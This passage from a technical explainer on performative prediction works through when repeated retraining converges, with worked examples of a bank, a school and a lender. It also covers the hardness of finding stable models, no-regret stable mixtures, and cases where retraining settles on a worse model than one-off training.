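Perdomo and colleagues show with counterexamples that none of the assumptions can be dropped. Their counterexample for strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so γ = 0. If the current model is θ = 1, the outcome is ε, which is positive, so the best fit is θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome −ε, and the best fit becomes 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, even if ε is 0.001. Because the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data that flips the sign of y moves the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

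Adding a penalty of ½λθ² to this loss supplies the missing curvature. The best fit is then −(εβ/λ)θ, as long as that lies within the permitted range. With ε = 0.01, β = 1 and λ = 0.02, the successive models are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, and they approach the stable point at 0. Perdomo and colleagues recommend such a penalty for smooth convex losses in general, but it usually moves the stable point because the developer is now minimising a different loss.

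Their counterexample for smoothness has a loss with a sharp corner:

C·max(−1, yθ) + ½γ(θ − 1)²

The outcome is again y = εθ. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 30, retraining alternates between 2 and −5. The best fit is at the corner, which moves far when y changes slightly.

Sensitivity must also be finite. If the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining under squared loss alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. The earlier example, in which forecasts diverged at ε = 1.2, shows why ρ must be below 1.

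These examples prove that the guarantee can fail if any one assumption is dropped, but retraining may still settle without that assumption. Some of the original conditions are also stricter than they need to be. Lee and Zrnic, whose results include ordinary performative prediction as a special case, require smoothness only in the data for full retraining, and they require only the average loss to be strongly convex. For instance, the loss ½(θ − y)² − xθ² curves downwards in θ when x = 1, but if x is equally often 1 and −1, the second term averages to zero and the average loss has curvature 1.

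Lee and Zrnic also improve the guarantee for developers who take one gradient step per deployment instead of fully retraining the model. When β = γ, the original theorem for single steps required ρ to be below ½ even with very small steps, and Perdomo and colleagues left open whether this stricter limit was necessary. Lee and Zrnic's result covers every ρ below 1, but the guaranteed convergence is slower than with full retraining. For the bank, at most 92% of the gap remains after each round, compared with at most 40% for full retraining.

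### Retraining on finite samples

A real dataset differs from the data at the stable point because the deployed model is not yet the stable one and because a sample never matches its population exactly. Perdomo and colleagues require samples large enough to keep the difference due to sampling to at most εr, where r is the distance from the stable point at which the developer is willing to stop.

While the model is more than r from the stable point, the sampling difference is no larger than the limit on the difference caused by the model. The two differences together are at most twice that limit, so each round multiplies the gap by at most 2ρ. The finite-sample theorem therefore requires ε < γ/(2β), or ρ < ½. Under that condition, the model comes within r of the stable point and, with high probability, stays within that distance.

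The sample size requirement is harder to meet. The required sample grows in proportion to (1/(εr))ᵛ, where v is the number of variables in each data point, times a factor that rises slowly over the rounds. The credit data that Perdomo and colleagues used have ten features and one outcome, so v = 11, and halving r multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

The factor of 2 in the condition comes from the choice of sample size. If the developer cut the permitted sampling difference to a fifth of εr, the same argument would give a factor of 1.2 and cover any ρ below 0.83. But with 11 variables, the required sample would be about 49 million times as large.

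Gao and colleagues avoid most of this data requirement. The original proof requires the sample to resemble the whole distribution, but retraining uses the data only through the average loss and its gradient, which are much easier to estimate. They prove that after any fixed number of rounds, the error from sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many variables there are, so halving the error takes four times the data instead of 2,048 times. But they assume that the probabilities of different data points change smoothly with the model, which rules out responses with a sharp threshold. Their result also describes what happens as samples grow, so it doesn't give an exact guarantee at a particular sample size.

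For a model with one parameter, their formula for the variance of the retrained model is

Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + S

S is the variance from the latest sample and g is the slope of the retraining map G, so g²Vₜ is the uncertainty carried over from earlier rounds. For the bank, g = 0.4, and the variance levels off at 1.19 times S. Gao and colleagues compared two kinds of 95% interval after 20 rounds in a simulated lending market with stronger feedback, where g was about 0.57. Intervals that counted only error from the latest sample contained their target 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for intervals that also included error from earlier rounds.

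If the response is unknown, estimating g requires extra deployments of slightly altered models, one for each parameter in each round. This is practical with five parameters but not with thousands.

To cover the stable point as well, Gao and colleagues widen the interval by the largest distance that might remain after t rounds, which is ρᵗ times a limit on the starting distance. This can make the interval much wider than necessary. In one experiment, a router learned whether a small language model should answer questions in a fast or a slow mode. The guaranteed limit on the remaining distance took 55 rounds to fall below 0.001, but near the stable point each retraining left at most about 7% of the previous distance. The limit can shrink this slowly because ρ describes the strongest response anywhere in the range of possible models, and the response near the stable point may be much weaker.

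Both analyses assume a fresh sample each round. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the same people react repeatedly. Its example is a navigation company that tests and retrains a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test drivers' behaviour then reflects several rounds of the company's predictions, so it is a poorer guide to how other drivers behave.

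Rodemann and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much worse the retrained model can do than the best available model in the wider population. The limit depends on the share of the sample that reacts and on the quantity ε(1 + L), where L is the most the best fit can move per unit change in the data. The contraction proof gives L = β/γ, which makes this quantity ε + ρ. The extra ε appears because they let each round's data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. When ε + ρ is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For the bank, ε + ρ is 0.8, so the limit levels off. At ε = 0.6, the sum would be 1.2 and the limit would keep growing, even though ρ would be only 0.6.

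Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of such limits with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). Treating those changes as responses to a model, the researchers calculate that a retrained model's logistic loss in the population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30. Of this, 0.29 comes from the changes and 0.01 from sampling. Predicting even odds for everybody gives a loss of 0.69, so a margin of 0.30 is very wide.

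The first model in such a sequence has the tightest guarantee, but a later model with a looser upper limit on its loss may still have a lower actual loss. The later rounds also help the developer estimate how many people will react after the full release.

### Measuring the response in predictions

Neural networks fail the original conditions at the outset, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. It usually is convex in their predictions. With squared loss, for example, moving a prediction away from the outcome always costs more, however complicated the network that produced it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* builds a convergence theorem on this fact. Besides sensitivity, it measures the distance between models in terms of predictions, and it requires strong convexity only there. The factor that multiplies the gap each round is

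√(Cε)·M/γ

As before, M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction. The new constant C limits how much rarer any type of applicant can become after deployment. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the rate by measuring the difference between two models on the data a deployed model produces, instead of on the original data.

The theorem requires measuring how far the data move with the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if one model produces data that another never produces. A counterexample shows that earth mover's distance, a less strict measure, isn't enough. Its model has one parameter, a slope, and each new slope is 3.75 divided by the old one. Retraining from a slope of 1.5 therefore alternates between 2.5 and 1.5, however small the sensitivity is in earth mover's distance.

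Full convergence also requires that the average of any two available models is itself available. A network of fixed size doesn't meet this condition. If the network can closely approximate the ideal predictions, a weaker result holds for squared loss, in which the factor doubles and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable point. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the approximation error.

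A simulated lender shows how demanding these conditions are. It rejects an applicant with probability q plus the predicted risk, where predictions range from 0 to 1 − q. Rejected applicants take on the features of a randomly chosen person. The factor is (1 − q)/q for a convex set of models and twice that for a neural network. At q = 0.7 these are 0.43 and 0.86, both below 1, so the guarantee covers both. At q = 0.6 they are 0.67 and 1.33, so it covers only the convex set. The theorem covers a neural network only if the lender rejects more than two thirds of applicants regardless of their predicted risk.

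### Reusing data from earlier deployments

Retraining on only the latest data cannot be guaranteed, in general, to shrink the gap faster than by a factor of ρ per round. Khorsandi and colleagues proved this by constructing problems in which the gap shrinks no faster than ρᵗ, up to a constant factor. The bank's problem is a simple case, since its gap shrinks by a factor of exactly 0.4 each round. Khorsandi and colleagues also proved a matching result for sensitivity measured in predictions. A faster guarantee therefore requires further assumptions or a different procedure.

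Their own procedure fits each new model to a mixture of data from several past deployments. This does not change the stable points, because once the model stops changing, all the datasets in the mixture come from the same distribution. For an equal mixture of the last two datasets, they report convergence when √ε·M/γ is below 2/√3 (about 1.155) instead of 1. This higher threshold applies when deployment hardly changes the mix of features, so that C is close to 1.

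The proof relies on a lemma that limits each change in the model to (√3/2)·√ε·M/γ times the larger of the previous two changes. The lemma, as stated, fails for some self-fulfilling feedback. For example, suppose forecasts must lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and a forecast of θ gives an event probability 0.5 + 0.99(θ − 0.5). Then √ε·M/γ is about 1.01, so the lemma would limit each change to 87% of the larger of the previous two, but each change is actually about 99% as large as the one before. The threshold of 1.155 therefore needs a different proof, at least for feedback of this kind.

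Whether old data help depends on the direction of the feedback. In the forecasting problem where the average outcome is m + εθ, ordinary retraining leaves 90% of the gap each round at both ε = −0.9 and ε = 0.9. Training on a mixture of the last two datasets leaves about 67% on average at ε = −0.9, because self-defeating feedback makes forecasts overshoot in alternate directions and averaging cancels much of the error. At ε = 0.9 the mixture leaves 93%, because self-fulfilling feedback keeps moving the forecasts the same way and old data slow them down.

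Khorsandi and colleagues also constructed a problem in which no weighting of past datasets can shrink the gap faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ, again up to a constant factor. Each deployment reveals how the data depend on just one more parameter, so old data contain no information about the remaining ones. At ρ = 0.9, a factor of 0.45 per round would shrink the gap a hundredfold in 6 rounds instead of 44, but nobody has shown that a weighting can reach that speed in general.

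### When only part of the data responds

All of these guarantees assume that only the model changes the data. When a share α of the data does not respond to the model, as in Lee and Zrnic's partially performative setting, the sensitivity of the data as a whole falls to (1 − α)ε, and each retraining multiplies the gap by (1 − α)ρ. If a quarter of the data is unresponsive, retraining can settle at any ρ below 1.33. The forecasts that diverged at ε = 1.2 would then converge, with the gap multiplied by 0.9 each time.

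However, the outside data may themselves change, and the stable point then moves between rounds. Lee and Zrnic prove that if α stays constant, an outside shift of size w moves the stable point by at most

αβw/(γ − (1 − α)εβ)

Suppose a quarter of the bank's branches offer only fixed-rate loans, so their default rate, u, doesn't depend on the forecast. The other branches still average 6 + 0.4θ. The overall default rate is

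0.75(6 + 0.4θ) + 0.25u = 4.5 + 0.3θ + 0.25u

The contraction factor is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If u stays at 6%, the stable forecast is 6/0.7, or about 8.57%. If a recession raises u by one point each round, the stable forecast rises by 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36 points a round, which equals the limit in the formula. The bank starts with a forecast of 6% in both cases. The table shows how far its forecast is from the current stable forecast, in percentage points.

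| Round | u fixed at 6% | u rising by one point a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The gap disappears if outside conditions stay fixed, but if they drift steadily it levels off at 0.51 points because the bank always trains on last round's data. Raising the unresponsive share to one half would lower the contraction factor to 0.2 but widen the permanent gap to 0.78 points.

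Lee and Zrnic found the same trade-off in a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people. They measured the total amount by which the performative risk of retraining exceeded that of the moving stable points. A larger unresponsive share reduced this total when the outside data stayed fixed, but increased it when the outside data changed at random each round.

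## What happens when feedback is too strong for retraining

A school makes one forecast of the risk that pupils in a year group will drop out, and gives them all extra help if the forecast is ½ or more. Suppose the help always works, and pupils who go without it always drop out. If the forecast is 1, the pupils get help and stay. Retraining on that outcome gives a forecast of 0, so the next pupils get no help and drop out. Retraining again gives a forecast of 1, and the forecast keeps alternating between 1 and 0 for as long as the school retrains. This example adapts the earlier threshold example from Perdomo and colleagues.

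No stable point exists here. A stable forecast would have to equal the outcome it produces, but a forecast of 0 produces 1 and a forecast of 1 produces 0. Grunberg and Modigliani's continuity argument doesn't apply, because at a forecast of ½ the outcome jumps from above the forecast to below it without ever equalling it.

Retraining also performs as badly as possible, because each new forecast misses by 1 and the squared loss is 1 every round. Suppose that before the model existed, teachers chose 40% of pupils for help, so 60% dropped out. One-off training would forecast 0.6, everyone would get help, no one would drop out, and the loss would be 0.36. The performative optimum is a forecast of ½, with a loss of 0.25.

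### Missing a stable point that exists

Stable points can still exist when feedback is strong. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists whenever sensitivity is finite, the loss is continuous and convex, and the permitted models form a bounded convex set that includes its boundary. The theorem sets no limit on ρ. Above ρ = 1, the usual problem is that retraining moves away from the stable point, or that nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

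In the forecasting problem with average outcome m + εθ, if m = 1 and ε = −1.2, the stable forecast is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. Retraining from a forecast of 1 gives −0.2, then 1.24, then −0.49, and each forecast is 20% further from the stable point than the last. If forecasts must lie between −10 and 10, the sixteenth retraining reaches 10, and the forecast then alternates between −10 and 10.

A different procedure, bisection, finds the stable point. Deploying 0 produces an average of 1, which is above the forecast, so the stable point is above 0. Deploying 5 produces an average of −5, which is below the forecast, so the stable point is also below 5. Each later deployment uses the midpoint of the remaining interval and halves it. After eleven deployments in total, the interval is narrower than 0.01.

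When ρ is exactly 1, retraining can alternate forever, as it did at ε = −1, but efficient methods exist in any number of dimensions. Anagnostides and colleagues point to Halpern iteration, which averages each retrained model with the starting model, giving the starting model less weight each time. If the outcome is always the negative of the forecast, a starting forecast of 1 is followed by 0, ⅓, 0, ⅕, 0, ⅐ and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 0.

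### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

Bisection worked because a number is either above or below the stable point. A model with many parameters has no such ordering, and the search can become intractable when ρ is just above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because each amounts to finding the end of a path through an enormous network, and a path with a known start must end somewhere. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm for them. They include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own.

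The proof turns a known hard problem into a retraining problem. The known problem is set in a box where each of d parameters lies between 0 and 1. Each point in the box has an arrow, which changes at a constant rate as the point moves. The task is to find a point where the arrow has zero length or pushes only against the walls. Earlier work had shown that this task is PPAD-complete, even for approximate answers.

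Now let each point x in the box be a model. Deploying x produces data z, equal to x plus a small number λ times the arrow at x. Under the loss ½‖x − z‖², retraining moves the model to z, or to the nearest point in the box if z lies outside it. The model therefore stays put exactly where the arrow is zero or pushes only against the walls, so a fast method for finding stable models would also solve the arrow problem. Moving the model shifts the data by the same amount, plus a change from the arrows of at most λ times that amount, so ρ is at most 1 + λ.

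Matching pennies is a small example. One player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The two parameters are the players' chances of showing heads, and the arrows point towards each player's better choice. The only stable point is the game's Nash equilibrium, where both players show heads half the time. With λ = 0.1, suitably scaled arrows give ρ ≈ 1.005, so each retraining moves the model 0.5% further from that point until it reaches a wall.

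A stable model is easy to find by hand with two parameters. It is harder with more because each parameter has a lower and an upper limit. Without these limits, a stable model would be the solution of a set of linear equations. But each parameter may end up at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so 20 parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

How close ρ is to 1 when the hardness begins depends on the accuracy δ that the developer wants. Anagnostides and colleagues measure accuracy by the largest improvement that the slope of the loss predicts from switching to any other permitted model, with the data held fixed. A smaller λ brings ρ closer to 1 but also shrinks the slopes, so the developer needs a smaller δ to locate the same point. Their theorem covers problems with ρ up to 1 + δ/0.0147, which is 1.068 for δ = 0.001.

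| Feedback strength | Worst-case difficulty of finding a δ-stable model |
|---|---|
| ρ up to 1 | time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
| ρ up to 1 + a constant times δ⁴ | time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
| ρ up to 1 + a small constant times δ | time polynomial in 1/δ |
| ρ up to 1 + δ/0.0147 | PPAD-complete |

The tractable range of ρ above 1 is very narrow. For example, when δ = 0.01, δ⁴ is one hundred-millionth. Anagnostides and colleagues proved the δ⁴ result themselves and credit the wider range to a 2025 method by Jelena Diakonikolas. They warn that a heavier penalty on the parameters could bring ρ below 1 but may eliminate the stable points worth finding.

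The problem remains difficult even when the response is known exactly. When the data respond at a constant rate, as in the proof, d + 1 well-chosen deployments reveal the whole response, and the remaining obstacle is computation. If the response can follow any smooth curve, the number of deployments becomes an obstacle too. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, in this case, a method that learns only by submitting models and seeing their retrained versions can need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with d. This second result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

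Both are worst-case results. They show that no efficient method can handle every problem in the hard range (for the first result, unless PPAD turns out to be easy), but real borrowers or pupils may respond much more simply than the arrows in the proof. For example, the forecasts that diverged at ε = −1.2 have a stable value, and two retrainings are enough to calculate it. Anagnostides and colleagues also leave open how hard it is to find stable models in ordinary strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better decision. They suspect it may be easier than the general problem.

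### Choosing among several models at random

The school can avoid the alternation by using more than one model. For example, it could toss a coin for each year group to choose between a forecast of 0.49 and one of 0.5. Half the groups then get no help and drop out, and the other half get help and stay. The average loss is ½ × 0.51² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.255. The best single forecast for the pooled outcomes is ½, with a loss of 0.25, so retraining could reduce the loss by only 0.005.

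This is a stable mixture, a set of models with a probability for each. A mixture is δ-stable if no single model would have had an average loss more than δ lower on the data that the mixture produced:

average of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average of DPR(θ, φ) + δ, for every model φ

Both averages are over models θ drawn from the mixture. An equal mixture of 0 and 1 fails badly, because its loss is 1, while a forecast of ½ would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes. So randomising over the forecasts that ordinary retraining produces is not enough.

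Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed how to find a stable mixture for any response, including one that jumps. The method uses a no-regret learner, an algorithm that chooses a model each round before seeing that round's data. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − the minimum over φ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; φ)

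The algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds, T, approaches zero for any data, even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model. This guarantee therefore covers data from a population that reacts to the model.

For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, is a no-regret algorithm. For the school, each new forecast becomes the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 1, the forecasts are

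1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, but their average settles near ½, so the forecasts also settle there. The next table compares the two kinds of retraining. The gap is the average loss of retraining on all data minus 0.25, the loss of the best single forecast in hindsight. The last column is the limit on this gap from Farina and Perdomo's theorem.

| Rounds | Average loss, latest data only | Average loss, all past data | Gap | Guaranteed limit |
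|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.194 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

After 1,000 rounds, the school can pick one of its 1,000 past forecasts at random for each new year group. This mixture is stable to within 0.003.

The proof works without a description of how the data respond to the deployed model. Regret and the definition of a stable mixture both compare the deployed models with the best single model on the data those deployments produced, so average regret equals the mixture's stability gap, apart from sampling error. Each round's sample may not represent the distribution it came from, but the resulting errors average zero given everything that came before, so the guarantee holds on average over the samples.

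Farina and Perdomo extend the argument to several learners that affect one another's data. An earlier theorem by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues required the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values to be below 1. If every lender in a market has ρ = 0.4, this condition holds for at most six lenders. The new result has no such condition. If every lender uses a no-regret algorithm, picking a round at random and using every lender's model from that round gives a mixture that no lender can improve on by switching to a single model.

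A further extension covers data that depend on the whole history of deployments, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits how much better a single model would have done on the data that arose, though redeploying an earlier model may no longer produce the same data.

The theorem holds for any response to the forecasts, but not for every loss. In their later paper, on minimising deployments, Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the outcome always equals the forecast and the loss is 1 minus the squared distance between them. Every forecast between 0 and 1 therefore has the maximum loss of 1. For any mixture of forecasts, switching to at least one of 0 and 1 would have reduced the average loss by at least 0.25 with the outcomes held fixed, so no mixture is close to stable. The loss in this example is not convex. A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters either, so these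 guarantees do not generally cover neural networks.

### How many deployments a stable mixture takes

No-regret algorithms can need a great many deployments. For a convex loss that is not strongly convex, the February paper's bound on the gap for gradient descent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of deployments. If the gradients and the range of models both have size 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, or 625 years for a platform that releases three models a month.

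The September paper reduces the number to about d·log(1/δ), ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For ten parameters and δ = 0.01, this is 46, and for δ = 0.0001 it is 92. The method repeatedly narrows the range of candidate models. It deploys a model near the middle of the range, collects data, and measures the slope of the loss there with the data held fixed. It then discards the side towards which the loss slopes upward. Once the remaining range is small enough, the method assigns a probability to each model already tried, which requires no new deployments.

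With a single forecast, this amounts to bisection. The school deploys ½ and the pupils stay, so the slope points to a lower forecast. It then deploys ¼ and the pupils drop out, so the slope points to a higher one. The next forecasts are ⅜, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, approaching ½ from below. After eight deployments, an equal mixture of the first forecast and the last is stable to within 0.002. Retraining on all past data takes more than 1,600 rounds to get that close.

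A method that needs fewer deployments can still need a lot of data. For a general convex loss, the sample needed for each deployment grows in proportion to 1/δ², so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as much data each time. With a strongly convex loss, the same reduction requires ten times as much.

Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better in general. When δ is below about 1/d, any method, randomised or not, needs at least a constant times the smaller of 1/δ² and d·log(1/δ) deployments on some problems. The proof recasts an ordinary convex optimisation problem as a performative one. Each deployment reveals the value and slope of a hidden convex function at one point, and the average of the models in a stable mixture comes close to that function's minimum. A method that found stable mixtures in fewer deployments would therefore contradict known lower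 bounds for convex optimisation.

### Turning a mixture into one model

A lender may not want an applicant's forecast to depend on a random draw from a mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo show that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the models' parameters, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, gives a single model that is itself δ-stable. The result requires the usual smoothness and strong convexity, and the mixture must satisfy a slightly stricter form of stability based on the slope of the loss. Their cutting method can produce such mixtures, but for strongly convex losses this takes the larger samples needed in the general convex case.

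This route is most useful just below the threshold, where ordinary retraining can be very slow, because the number of deployments the cutting method needs does not depend on how close ρ is to 1. However, δ limits how much the averaged model could gain from retraining, not its distance from the exact stable point. Near ρ = 1 that distance can be large even when δ is small, and at ρ = 1 the theorem gives no limit on it.

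Averaging fails for the school, whose response has no finite ρ. The mean of 0.49 and 0.5 is 0.495, which is below the threshold, so no pupil gets help and all of them drop out. Retraining would then change the forecast to 1. The mixture is stable only because it keeps forecasts on both sides of the threshold.

### A stable mixture can be worse than one-off training

For the school, the mixture also predicts well. Its average loss approaches 0.25, the same as the performative optimum and lower than the 0.36 of one-off training. But a stable mixture can also predict worse than one-off training. In an earlier example, higher forecasts made outcomes more variable, and the stable forecast had twice the performative risk of the one-off forecast. Retraining on all past data leads to that same stable forecast. A mixture of the retrained forecasts concentrates there, so its performative risk also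 approaches twice that of one-off training.

Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case a stable solution can have the highest possible performative risk. They leave open which kinds of response would make stable solutions optimal.

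## Why retraining can settle on a poor model

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved a reassuring limit on how far apart the two can be. If L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves, then every stable point lies within

2L_zε/γ

of every performative optimum.

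To prove the limit, suppose the optimum is at distance d from the stable point. Deploying the optimum instead of the stable model moves the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. But the stable model is the best fit to its own data, so the optimum's loss on those data is higher by at least ½γd². The optimum can have the lower performative risk only if the reduction from moving the data is at least as large as this increase, so ½γd² ≤ L_zεd. Dividing by ½γd gives the limit, d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

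The excess risk of the stable point is at most the gain minus the cost, L_zεd − ½γd². Whatever d is, this cannot exceed (L_zε)²/(2γ), so halving the sensitivity cuts the limit to a quarter. (Perdomo and colleagues published a looser limit, which also depends on how fast the loss changes with the parameters.)

For the bank, suppose forecasts and branch default rates lie between 0 and 20%. The loss ½(z − θ)² then changes by at most 20 per percentage point of z, so L_z = 20, and the distance limit is 2 × 20 × 0.4 = 16 points. The true distance is zero, since 10% is both stable and optimal. For normally distributed outcomes, L_z is infinite under squared loss, so the theorem gives no limit.

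*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) analyses the same distance when the developer also guards against errors in the observed distribution, and describes it as an irreducible gap that doesn't depend on the algorithm. This holds for retraining and for the paper's gradient method because both converge to the same stable point, but a method that minimised performative risk directly would not stop at that point.

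### Converging to the highest risk

Miller and colleagues showed that the distance limit can be empty. In their example, the data consist of a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is

−βθz + ½γθ²

The first term rewards a model that is large and has the same sign as the outcome, and the second charges for size. Replacing z with εθ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (½γ − εβ)θ² = γ(½ − ρ)θ²

Retraining treats z as fixed and moves from θ to ρθ, so for any ρ below 1 it converges to zero, the only stable point. Zero is also the optimum if ρ is below ½. If ρ is between ½ and 1, the risk formula has the opposite sign, so zero has the highest risk.

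With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and models between −1 and 1, the risk is −0.3θ², so the best models are −1 and 1. Retraining from 1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, and the risk rises from −0.3 to −0.192, then −0.123, approaching 0. The distance limit of 2ρ = 1.6 rules out no permitted model, because all of them are within 1 of zero. Allowing models between −10 and 10 increases the stable point's excess risk from 0.3 to 30.

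This loss isn't a measure of forecasting error, but ordinary forecasts can behave the same way. Suppose a forecast p gives an event the probability ½ + a(p − ½), so that a forecast of 50% is correct and a higher or lower one pulls the probability with it. Under the squared loss (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the performative risk is

¼ + (1 − 2a)(p − ½)²

Here ρ = a. With a = 0.98, retraining moves the forecast slowly towards 50%, where the risk is 0.25. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and the risk would be 0.01.

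The forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it implies. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibration does not guarantee low performative risk, using a problem whose risk is also highest at ½ and could be as low as 0.01. It concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately.

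### Why the threshold is one half

Miller and colleagues proved that performative risk is convex when ρ is below ½ and one further condition holds. A convex risk curve has no local minima other than the optimum, so a developer who keeps moving downhill will reach it. When ρ is above ½, the curve can bend the other way, as it does in both examples above.

The number arises because a change in θ alters both the data and the model under test. The curvature of the performative risk therefore has three parts:

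- Changing the model under test contributes at least γ.
- Changing the data contributes at least zero, if the further condition holds.
- The interaction between the two can subtract up to εβ, and it counts twice.

The total is at least γ − 2εβ, or γ(1 − 2ρ), which is positive when ρ is below ½. The convergence proof for retraining subtracts the interaction term εβ from γ only once, so its threshold is ρ = 1.

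Miller and colleagues call the further condition mixture dominance. For any two models, it compares a third, fixed model's loss on two datasets. The first dataset comes from deploying the average of the two models, and the second pools equal amounts of data from deploying each separately. The loss on the first must be no higher than the loss on the second. The same must hold for weighted averages, with the data pooled in the same proportions. The two losses are equal when the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is a linear function of the parameters.

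It fails if the middle model produces unusual data. Suppose forecasts of 4% and 12% both lead to a default rate of 5% at every branch, but a forecast of 8% leads to 9%. A fixed forecast of 5% then has zero loss on the pooled data from the 4% and 12% forecasts, but a loss of ½ × 4² = 8 on the data from the 8% forecast.

For some responses, performative risk stays convex however strong the feedback is. In a location-scale family, the model shifts the data and stretches them, both in proportion to its parameters. With one parameter and a noise term u of mean 0 and variance 1,

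z = (σ₀ + sθ)u + m + bθ

Under squared loss with the usual factor of ½, the curvature of the performative risk is (1 − b)² + s², which is never negative. Squared loss curves upwards in the data as well as in the parameters, and the curvature in the data offsets the interaction between the two. The loss −βθz + ½γθ² is linear in z, so it lacks that curvature.

Miller and colleagues apply this to election forecasts. If predicting a large margin dissuades people from voting, and the margin moves in proportion to the model's parameters, the performative risk is convex under squared or absolute error, however strong the feedback is.

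Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but it doesn't bring the stable point closer to it. In another example, the forecast is θ, the strength of feedback is ε, and outcomes have mean m and standard deviation εθ. Retraining settles on a forecast of m however strong the feedback is. The optimum is lower, at m/(1 + ε²), because a smaller forecast makes outcomes less variable. The stable point has 25% more risk than the optimum at ε = 0.5 and twice as much at ε = 1.

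### When every model is stable

Retraining can also preserve whatever model it starts with. Miller and colleagues give an example in which outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose average equals the forecast. (In their full version, the average and the forecast are both proportional to a feature x.) A forecast of 4 produces outcomes that average 4, so it is the best fit to its own data and retraining doesn't change it. The same is true of a forecast of 1.

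The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its average, so the performative risk is ½θ². The forecast of 4 has a risk of 8, and the forecast of 1 has a risk of 0.5. A developer who started at 4 would find no fault with the model, however much data they collected. In this example ρ is exactly 1, so the convergence theorem does not apply, but retraining still settles immediately and never improves on one-off training.

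Miller and colleagues suggest that many real predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Their example is a pupil who hears a prediction of a low exam grade, stops studying and then gets a low grade.

### Losing to a model trained once

Retraining can also do worse than one-off training, even well inside the range where convergence is guaranteed. In the earlier example where higher forecasts made outcomes more variable, retraining ended with twice the risk of one-off training. A general version of that example shows when to expect this.

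Let outcomes follow a normal distribution with average m + bθ and variance σ² + s²θ², and suppose that they averaged m before deployment. The loss is ½(z − θ)². Leaving out the constant ½σ², which no forecast can change, the performative risk is

½s²θ² + ½(m + bθ − θ)²

The first term is the loss from the extra spread that the forecast causes, and the second is the loss from missing the average. One-off training deploys θ = m, and retraining converges to θ = m/(1 − b). Their risks are

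one-off training: ½m²(b² + s²)

converged retraining: ½m²s²/(1 − b)²

A general formula from Miller and colleagues gives an upper bound of √(b² + s²) on ρ here, so retraining must settle whenever b² + s² is below 1. In the earlier example, m = 1 and b = s = 0.5, so the bound is about 0.71 and the two risks are 0.25 and 0.50. The next table shows both parts of the example's loss after each retraining.

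| Retrainings | Forecast | Loss from missing the average | Loss from extra spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.008 | 0.383 | 0.39 |
| Many | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Each update looks like an improvement before deployment. On the data produced by the forecast of 1, a forecast of 1.5 would cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.125. Once the developer deploys it, the loss rises to 0.31. A developer who compared each update's expected loss with its loss after deployment would notice the difference, but one who only tested new models on current data would approve every update.

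One-off training happens to be optimal here. The optimum is m(1 − b)/[s² + (1 − b)²], which equals m whenever s² = b(1 − b). For other values, one-off training falls short of the optimum but can still beat retraining. Converged retraining has the higher risk when

b² + s² < s²/(1 − b)²

For b between 0 and 1, this rearranges to

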